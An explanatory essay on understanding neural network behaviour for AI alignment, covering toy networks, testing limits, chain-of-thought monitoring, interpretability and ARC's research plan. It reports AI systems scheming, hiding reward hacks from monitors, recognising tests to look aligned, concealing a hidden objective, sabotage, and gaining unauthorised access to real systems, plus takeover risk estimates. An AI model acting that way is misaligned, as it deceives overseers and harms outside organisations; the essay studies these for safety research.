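# Explaining Neural Network Behaviour for AI Alignment, and What Mathematics Could Add

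## Neural networks, training, and what it means to explain behaviour

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers set by a training procedure, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Today's leading AI systems, including the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks. Their developers can read all of these numbers and run the program as often as they like, but they cannot explain most of what a large network does.

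An explanation of a neural network's behaviour accounts for why the network behaves as it does, using its internal structure or its training and not only examples of its outputs. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend, disagree about how much they need such explanations, what an explanation should look like, and whether anyone can find one for a network of commercial size.

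### A network small enough to check by hand

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network as layers of connected units, called neurons after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each number by the strength of that connection (its *weight*) and adds up the results. It then applies a simple fixed function to the sum, commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

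Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the middle and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- output = h₁ + h₂

It has six weights: 1 and −1 going into the first neuron, −1 and 1 going into the second, and 1 and 1 going into the output. On the input (3, 5), the first neuron gets 3 − 5 = −2, so its activation is 0. The second gets 5 − 3 = 2, so its activation is 2, and the output is 0 + 2 = 2. On (5, 3), the two activations swap and the output is again 2. So the network computes the gap between two numbers, although none of its weights is labelled "gap". Without the ReLU, the two sums would cancel and the output would be 0 on every input.

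Larger networks repeat the pattern. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are grids of weights, a network with two middle layers is M(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)). This is a case of the general definition in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Language models use a more elaborate design called the transformer, and the largest have trillions of weights and other adjustable numbers. They still compute their outputs by arithmetic of this kind, and anyone who has the weights can print out every step.

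### How training sets the weights

Developers set the weights of a large network indirectly rather than by hand. They choose a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the output they want, and a procedure that adjusts the weights to lower it. The usual procedure, *gradient descent*, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

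Suppose the four weights into the middle neurons are already right, and only the two weights into the output, u (from h₁) and v (from h₂), still need training. They start at the random values −1 and 0.5. The training input is (3, 5), and the output should be 2. The activations are h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, so the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The loss is the squared error, (1 − 2)² = 1. The slope of the loss with respect to v is 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4, so raising v lowers the loss. Subtracting 0.1 times the slope from v raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, which brings the output to 1.8 and the loss to 0.04. A second step brings v to 0.98 and the loss to 0.0016.

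Meanwhile, u has not moved, because its slope is 2 × (1 − 2) × h₁ and h₁ is 0. If the larger number comes second in every training example, h₁ is always 0 and u stays at −1 however long training goes on. The trained network then computes x₂ − x₁, which equals the gap only when the larger number comes second.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output if u = 1 | Output if u = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
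| (3, 5) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 9) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (5, 3) | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on the training inputs get the same loss. A low loss therefore shows that the network behaves correctly on those inputs, but not which computation it uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, makes the same point about large models: two of them can behave identically while one relies on robust features of its input and the other on brittle shortcuts. Even matching outputs on far more than the training inputs would not identify the computation. A network with three middle neurons that computes 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁) gives the right gap for every pair of non-negative numbers, in either order, but uses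 a different computation to get it. It gives wrong answers only when at least one input is negative.

The toy example makes training look less selective than it is. Real training data are varied, and training strengthens a pattern that helps on many examples more often than one that helps on a few. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training favours, cites this as the reason language models learn general patterns of language instead of only memorising their training texts. Training therefore tends to favour some computations over others, but the loss alone does not show which ones a particular network has learned.

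### Averages, samples and changes of input

A statement such as "the network is usually right" makes sense only relative to some range of inputs. An *input distribution* assigns a probability to each possible input. The *expected value* of a network's output, or of its loss, is the average over that distribution, weighted by probability. Mathematicians write the expected output of a network M as E[M(x)], where x is drawn from the distribution.

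The standard way to estimate an expected value is *sampling*, which means drawing inputs at random from the distribution, running the network on each, and averaging the results. Gradient descent relies on sampling, since in practice each step uses the average loss over a batch of examples. The expected squared error of a sample average equals the variance of the output (a measure of its spread) divided by the number of samples. The typical error therefore shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, so one more correct decimal place requires a hundred times as many.

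The toy network's training inputs are two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with the smaller one first. The expected gap between them is exactly 1/3, which a short integral gives without any sampling. A single gap typically differs from that average by about 0.24, so an estimate from a hundred samples is off by about 0.024, and one from ten thousand by about 0.0024. Wu and colleagues use the same comparison between sampling and exact calculation to motivate their search for ways to estimate a network's average output from its weights.

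Detecting a small difference by sampling takes many samples. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a circuit that outputs 0 or 1 and averages 0.49, where a naive calculation would give 0.5. Telling the two averages apart takes about 10,000 samples, at which point the typical error is 0.005, half of the difference. Rare events are even harder to detect. A failure that occurs on one input in a billion has about a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in those 10,000 samples.

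Sampling also assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Random draws justify this assumption for averages, as long as the new inputs come from the same distribution. When they come from a different one, which is called a *distribution shift*, the square-root rule no longer applies. For example, the faulty toy network with u = −1 (and v now trained all the way to 1) has an average output of 1/3 on the training distribution, exactly like the correct network, and no number of samples from that distribution would distinguish them. If the two numbers instead arrive in random order, the correct network still averages 1/3, but the faulty one averages 0.

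Paul Christiano directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on mathematical explanations of networks. He sees this kind of ignorance as the root of the alignment problem. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he argues that people who do not know why a network works cannot know which changes to its inputs would stop it working. That may be a little strong as a general rule, since a developer who happened to try one reversed pair on the toy network would have found the fault immediately without any explanation. But it is hard to know which pair to try. For a language model, nobody can write down even the ordinary input distribution. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher's personal overview of the organisation's work, notes that such distributions are often defined only through a large number of examples.

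### Alignment, reward-seeking and scheming

Bengio and colleagues define *alignment* as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. ARC works on a narrower problem it calls intent alignment, which is training models to be helpful and honest. Its concern is models that try to manipulate and deceive people.

The worry concerns *reinforcement learning*, which developers use to finish training a language model. They score the model's outputs with a number, the reward, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A *reward-seeking* model chooses whatever it predicts will score highly, whether or not that is what its developers intended. A *scheming* model behaves well in training and testing so that it can pursue other goals later. Words like "seeking" need not imply anything about an inner life. *The behavioral selection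 model* uses motivations only to predict what a model will do, without claiming that any part of the network is structured like a desire.

Suppose a coding model earns reward when its programs pass a set of tests. A model that aims to write correct code will pass most of them, but so will a reward-seeker, or a schemer that passes tests because good scores lead to wide use. If some of the tests contain mistakes, passing those tests requires wrong code, so the model that aims for correct code scores lower than the other two, and training pushes away from the motive the developers wanted.

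The motives that score best all produce the same behaviour in training. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that they lead to different behaviour afterwards, because a model that seeks long-term power would have reason to disable oversight once it had the chance, while a model with a collection of narrow habits for passing tests would probably not. As with the toy network, outputs that match on the training inputs can differ later, but here much more is at stake. How likely either motive is to arise remains open. Christiano himself says it is unclear whether scaling up current training would produce models that robustly seek reward, and the follow-up essay acknowledges that selection by behaviour leaves out other influences, such as a model's own reflection on its goals, which might matter more.

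### Three questions inside one "why"

Suppose the faulty toy network outputs −2 on the input (5, 3), and its owner asks why.

One answer describes the computation. The first neuron had activation 2 and its weight into the output is −1, while the second neuron had activation 0. This completely explains the output for this input, but it does not explain the network's output for any other input.

Another answer is about training. The weight u began at −1 by chance, and every training example had the larger number second, so the slope for u was always zero. The finished weights contain no record of this, so an investigator needs the starting values and the training data, or a theory of what gradient descent tends to do with data like these.

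Another answer covers a whole class of inputs. Whenever x₁ is larger than x₂, the second neuron outputs zero and the first outputs x₁ − x₂, so the network's output is −(x₁ − x₂), which is negative. This holds for infinitely many inputs, including ones no one has tested, and we could have used it to predict the failure before it happened.

Each of these questions takes a minute to answer for a network with six weights, but for a language model they differ greatly in difficulty. An engineer can always print the arithmetic behind a single output, but it involves far too many multiplications to be useful to a reader, so the question about computation becomes one of finding a shorter description that is still true. Explaining behaviour across a class of inputs is harder still. Christiano's example is a batch of randomly generated maths problems for GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model. He can run the model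 and report that it solves most of them, but he cannot predict the rate by analysing how it works. This question matters most to anyone worried about distribution shift or scheming, because the inputs in doubt are ones that no tester has seen. Work on the other two questions may still be the way to answer it.

Some researchers and developers think that carefully testing and monitoring what models do may be enough, with explanations as a supplement at most. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which Barez and colleagues survey, try to reverse-engineer a trained network's computation, usually into parts that people can understand, such as features (the concepts a network represents) and circuits (the pathways that combine them). Learning theorists try to use the training data and procedure to derive what a network will learn to compute. Others want proofs that a network behaves a certain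 way on every input in a stated class. ARC is pursuing heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it. It accepts that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person.

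## Whether observing behaviour is enough

Instead of explaining a model, developers can test it, release it if nothing goes wrong, and keep watching it afterwards. They already do this, and it catches many problems. But the approach is limited by how many cases they can observe and by which failures a test can reveal.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive in use, and a tester runs it on N inputs drawn at random from the same distribution. The chance that it passes all N tests is (1 − p)^N. For small p this is close to e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So if the true failure rate were higher than 3/N, the model would pass all N tests less than 5% of the time. N tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 3/N on the failure rate with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

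With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If people then use the model a billion times, a failure rate at the bound would produce about 300,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests.

| Clean tests | Bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses, at the bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
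| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true rate can lie anywhere below the bound, including zero. Testers can also improve on random sampling by searching for inputs likely to cause failures, and once a model is in wide use, its developer can treat real uses as further tests. This is probably enough for ordinary mistakes, since the developer can find and fix them after release. Fixing failures after release does not help when even one would be too harmful to accept, which is why ARC hopes to use a model's structure to estimate how often rare failures occur.

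The calculation also assumes that failures show up in tests as often as they would in use. Suppose tests reveal only a fraction d of them, because the rest happen only outside tests or look like successes. Then N clean tests bound p × d by 3/N, so the bound on p rises to 3/(dN). For 10,000 clean tests, that bound is 0.06% if d is a half, and there is no bound if d is zero. The more worrying arguments against relying on behaviour are reasons to think d could be small.

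### When tests miss the failures that matter

The toy network that gave −2 for the input (5, 3) had a d of zero on its training distribution, without any deception. A capable model is harder to judge by its behaviour because it may also be able to tell a test from real use. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that current systems already know when people are evaluating them, which would help a schemer look aligned in every test.

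The training loss has the same limitation, as the toy network showed. In the comments on that post, Christiano calls relying on this loss a bet on how a model will generalise, and more training examples of the same kind do not show whether the bet is correct.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, deliberately produced a model with this sort of gap. They taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic. It learned to cheat, but also began to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, taking actions through software tools. Chat tests alone would not have revealed this. The researchers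 found it by running tests closer to real use, so the experiment supports better testing at least as much as it supports looking inside the model.

Penalties can make d smaller. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a developer can have a second model check it for signs of misbehaviour. If the developer also penalises whatever the second model finds, the first model can lower the penalty either by behaving better or by leaving the misbehaviour out of its reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on OpenAI's experiments with this kind of monitoring, describes models that learned to hide their intent under enough training pressure.

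Google published measurements of this effect in October 2026. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Over the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

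If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent, so silent hacks roughly quadrupled. Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader was not given the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That comparison is the best reason to attribute the change to the penalty rather than to training in general.

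The result comes from a small run that fed into no production model, and the behaviour was cheating on tasks, not scheming. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so a monitor reading its reasoning could have found many of them. Google's run penalised the reasoning itself, so it does not test Christiano's broader worry that penalising bad *actions* produces models that try harder to avoid getting caught. Developers can avoid this penalty by hiding the reasoning from the grader, and Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

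### Two assessments of Claude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from the available evidence that a set of models is safe enough. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behaviour without anyone knowing. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, on the details of how it trained these models, and on direct assessments of them. Anthropic rates it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist, so its argument depends largely on the claim that it does not. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects, either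 of which would lower d.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed the misalignment section of this report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

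This matters because a safety case that relies on limited capability gets weaker with each more capable model, unless the other evidence improves. The reviewers found gaps in the evidence, but they did not find a misaligned model. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. The review also does not show that explanations derived from a model's weights would fill the gaps, and better behavioural evidence might fill them instead.

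In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recommends that companies and outside investigators produce and publish much more concrete evidence about how models behave. They would do this by forming hypotheses about a model and finding creative ways to test them. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

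Anthropic has also had to explain actual misbehaviour. During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

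Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. In a statement at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment issues: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models.

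Behavioural testing had already found the tendencies, and a properly isolated test environment would have prevented the harm without any theory of what was going on inside the model. This is a reason to do ordinary testing and isolation well. But one incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The clean result from 481 million transcripts also depends on a filter that looked for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses. It therefore covers incidents like these four, but is little evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no such trace.

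It is also harder to establish why a model acted than what it did. According to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from that claim. A transcript can show that a model wrote "this must be a simulation", but it is weaker evidence of whether that belief caused the next action or was an excuse for it. An account of the model's internal computation might settle such questions, if researchers could produce one.

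### The case for better testing and training

Besides counting failures, researchers can change a model's circumstances and observe how its behaviour changes. Researchers who did this with DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese language model, found that whether it gamed its tasks depended on its beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability. They learned something about its motives without reverse-engineering any weights.

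A model's written reasoning is even more informative. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-4o monitored o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, far more effectively by reading its chain of thought than by watching only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from most of the leading AI companies, calls this a new but fragile opportunity for safety. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why it works. The transformer design forces models to write down their reasoning on hard tasks, and models are bad at suppressing information in that reasoning even when told to. If deceiving a careful overseer takes difficult reasoning, then some of the plan should appear in writing. The monitor can work with an incomplete record of the computation as long as the text contains enough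 of the plan to reveal it.

Monitors can also use a model's internals without explaining them. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes putting probes into production. These are small classifiers that check a network's activations for a particular signal. A probe can be useful even if nobody knows why the signal is there.

Developers need to catch problems early enough to correct them, and to keep doing so as models improve, but they don't need a guarantee about every possible input. The experiment with the cheating model suggests that one way to catch problems early is to make safety training and tests cover the settings where the model will be used. These methods already run on the largest models, while no method can yet derive a full explanation of models that size.

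The main weakness is that the conditions could change. Korbak lists drift away from readable English, direct and indirect training pressure on the reasoning, and a shift to reasoning inside the network's activations, where no text appears. Google's run is an example of direct pressure. The shift away from text may have started too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its chain of thought, which nobody knew at release because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. Researchers can adapt behavioural methods to such changes, but only if someone notices them in time.

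### How likely current methods are to break down

Christiano takes the case for current methods seriously, and his probability estimates favour it. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), he sorted the large majority of alignment research into three kinds.

*Understanding and shaping generalisation* means learning how misalignment arises in training and adjusting training to make good outcomes more likely. Christiano finds this promising, but thinks the individual approaches' chances of success are highly correlated. All of them fail if very capable models end up pursuing whatever is rewarded in training, however developers set up the details.

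*Preventing malicious behaviour* covers monitoring and control systems meant to stop takeover attempts, along with training changes that remove the incentive for them. He expects this to fail once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out to them, and nobody knows when that will happen.

*Detecting misalignment* covers evaluations and much of interpretability. It can justify action and guide regulation, but a developer who finds a problem still needs a way to fix it, which means doing more work on generalisation or prevention, or else slowing down.

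Christiano estimates a 20-30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. Even if the methods could still work in principle, he thinks it fairly likely that developers would lose control by applying them badly. He gives a similar figure for AI takeover overall, but calls the match a bit coincidental because people might also prevent takeover by finding new methods or agreeing not to build systems they cannot control.

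A commenter in the same thread objected that it makes no sense to ask whether current methods will scale to superintelligence, because they already fail to align existing models. The commenter argued that most of what companies call alignment is more reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards, and that the recent cybersecurity incidents seemed to occur at similar rates across companies that invest very different amounts in alignment. Developers were supervising their models so poorly that some break-ins went unnoticed for weeks.

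Christiano replied that existing systems will not take over, and that developers are nowhere near the limits of existing methods, such as adjusted training environments and simple monitors. He expects that putting much more effort into these methods could significantly reduce the chance of takeover.

The commenter and Christiano are partly answering different questions. The incidents support the commenter's claim that today's models do things their developers do not want, but they do not show that current methods are close to allowing a takeover, which is the failure Christiano is estimating. Monitoring that takes weeks to notice a break-in supports both sides, because it is failing now but could improve a lot. The commenter's better point is that nobody has shown what these methods look like at their limit, so the claim that they would work there is an extrapolation. Christiano's estimate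 of 20-30% is also an extrapolation, and he introduces it as a guess.

### Explanation as a backup plan

Christiano concedes that the untapped potential of existing methods is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. If disaster is most likely to come from carelessly applying methods that could have worked, a talented researcher might do more good by applying them carefully. The argument for working on explanation has to be that the other approaches could all fail together, and that it would then be too late to start on an alternative.

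Christiano expects a successful effort to gain time would add months or years, not decades. Urgent threats would take up much of the available attention in that period, and AI help with open-ended conceptual research might still be poor. He also doesn't expect researchers to learn much from the failures themselves. In his view, a model that tries to take over a government need not be conceptually different from one that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to earn reward. So researchers might as well do some of the thinking now. ARC's plan is to find explanations for how models behave in training, use them to predict behaviour elsewhere, and build those predictions into the loss. Christiano calls this the most promising single backup plan if the usual methods fail.

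Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits, he estimates that the next few years of work would reduce the risk of takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If that reduction came entirely from the 10% chance of success, success would have to remove about a fifth of the risk on average. Any contribution from the smaller benefits would lower that figure. Removing a fifth of the risk is a large effect for a method nobody has made work yet, though Christiano does expect success to cut the risk by a lot.

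David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he no longer believed in the plan. He later wrote that he gave the ambitious version roughly a 0% chance of success, while his colleagues usually gave it 10-20%. He objected that parts of the plan may be impossible in theory, but mostly that it was extremely ambitious and ARC had almost nothing in place. He acknowledged that 0% might sound overconfident, but said the stakes were so high that he would have stayed if he had thought the chance was any larger.

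Matolcsi still saw a decent chance that the work would produce a useful technique along the way, and thought ARC deserved credit for having a plan at all. One of his former colleagues replied that the best case for the research lies between the full plan succeeding and a useful by-product turning up by luck. The colleague argued that if ARC could develop a formal framework for heuristic arguments well enough to apply it convincingly to neural networks, the framework would quite likely be useful for something, even if the current plans for using it were wrong.

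Whether the work is worth a researcher's time depends on which figure is right, 10% or roughly zero, and neither is based on a track record. Matolcsi judged the plan as it stood when he left. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now had bolder and more falsifiable answers to most of his questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge those answers. If ARC's bet is wrong, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

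## Explanations that people can read

A developer who does not trust a clean test record can look for evidence inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this by looking for features and circuits.

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have it easier than other scientists in some ways. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that they can repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number inside the network while it runs. But they do not know in advance which quantities matter. The useful ones are generally not single weights or neurons, so researchers have to guess what they are and test the guess.

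### Finding a feature

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as whether a text is in French. The simplest way to look for one is to train a small classifier, called a *probe*. Researchers collect inputs with and without the property, record the activations h at some layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe typically computes w·h + b and predicts that the property is present when the result is positive. If it also classifies new inputs correctly, the activations carry information about the property.

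The faulty toy network, which outputs h₂ − h₁, has a feature of this kind. A probe that outputs "yes" whenever h₁ is above zero is always correct about whether the first number is larger. But a working probe does not show that the network uses the information. If the weight from h₁ to the output were 0 instead of −1, the probe would work just as well, even though h₁ would no longer affect the output.

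Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore set two further conditions for activations to represent a property. Removing the information must change how the network performs its task, and copying in activations from a different input must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. The toy network meets both. On (5, 3), setting h₁ to 0, which is called *ablation*, changes the output from −2 to 0. On (3, 5), the activations are (0, 2) and the output is 2. Replacing them with (2, 0), the activations from (5, 3), changes the output to −2, as if the larger number had come first. Researchers call this *activation patching*.

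A probe only finds properties that someone thought to look for. Reading features directly from individual neurons is difficult because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been *superposition*. On this view, a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap.

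Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts, with the patterns cat = (1, 0), car = (0, 1) and dog = (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for cats and dogs, and the second for cars and dogs, so neither has a single meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to undo this overlap. It turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Wx + b), and then rebuilds x from that list. Training lowers the sum of the rebuilding error and a penalty on the size of the entries in z. The penalty pushes most entries to zero, and each one that remains is a candidate feature.

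Here we can set the weights by hand. For a concept with pattern d, we let z = 5·ReLU(d·x − 0.8) and rebuild x by adding up the patterns, each multiplied by its z.

| What is present | Activations | z for cat, car, dog | Rebuilt activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) |
| Dog | (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Faint cat | (0.5, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
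| Cat and car | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 3 | (2.8, 3.4) |

The autoencoder perfectly recovers a single concept at full strength, but it misses the faint cat, and when a cat and a car appear together it wrongly detects a strong dog. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the method, often described as purely data-driven, assumes that few features are active at once and that the network represents them linearly. Some popular designs also assume that a feature is rarely both faint and important. Even a perfect autoencoder produces numbered features without names, so a person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate each one and propose a label.

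### Linking features into a circuit

A *circuit* is a set of features or network components, together with the connections between them, that produces some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, usually by setting each activation to its average value rather than to zero. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is sufficient for it. If ablating the circuit itself destroys the behaviour, the circuit is also necessary.

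A well-known circuit from 2022 explains how a language model handles a small piece of grammar. Given a sentence like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Leo Gao notes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that this circuit needed more than two dozen attention heads, the transformer components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500 in total. The explanation also left out the model's other main type of layer.

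Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, reports that his group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. The group also used a somewhat stricter test, which takes averages over all the pretraining text instead of only over sentences of the John-and-Mary type. This mostly removes the information those sentences share, such as the presence of two names, which components outside the circuit could otherwise still supply.

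The group trained new models designed to have simple circuits, so its results are not directly comparable with those from 2022. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that extending the technique to existing models would be feasible.

A still stricter test, *causal scrubbing*, replaces activations with those from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. If the toy network depends only on the signed gap between its inputs, running it on (3, 5) with the activations from (1, 3) swapped in should give the same output. It does, because both pairs produce the activations (0, 2). But on real models, according to Gao, the strongest tests researchers have devised give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers measure progress with weaker ones.

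### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation is about the network itself, not the larger system of tools, prompts and repeated sampling around it. Explaining an AI agent by reading its chain of thought therefore doesn't count. An *ontic* explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions that only help a person predict the output. A *causal-mechanistic* explanation traces an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. Correlations, general laws and statements of purpose, such as "this neuron is there to detect cats", don't qualify. An explanation is *falsifiable* if some experiment could show it to be wrong.

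They also call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. For example, the three-neuron formula 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁) gives the same outputs as the correct two-neuron gap network on non-negative inputs, but its intermediate steps differ. On (3, 5) the formula's intermediate values are 0, 5 and 3, while the network's are 0 and 2. This mismatch matters when inputs can be negative. On (−1, 2) the network outputs 3, but the formula gives 2.

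The model-level condition may be the most awkward part of the definition for alignment. The systems that people worry about increasingly act over many steps, use tools and work with copies of themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining one network may not be enough to explain such a system.

The programme also depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms a network uses to generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. ARC's heuristic arguments do not need the conjecture because they do not aim to be readable by people.

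### Exposing what a model had hidden

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and tested whether investigators could discover it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its outputs, and not to admit this. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it.

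The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing itself. Their success is good evidence that access beyond ordinary conversation helps. However, the same three teams had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show how much interpretability contributed.

A case from later that year, involving a real product, better isolates the contribution of a model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

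A team led by Jack Lindsey responded by using a *steering vector*. To make one, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ mainly in one property, here whether the situation looks like a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other to get a vector v. They can then replace the activations h with h − αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength of the intervention. When the team used this method to partly suppress Sonnet 4.5's representation of being tested, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

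The 0% result was therefore a very poor measure of alignment, however many tests it was based on. The 8% result showed that the tests had stopped working, which Anthropic needed to know before release, but it is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use. Altering a model's activations can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues call it a core difficulty to verify that the intervention has removed only the model's awareness of the test.

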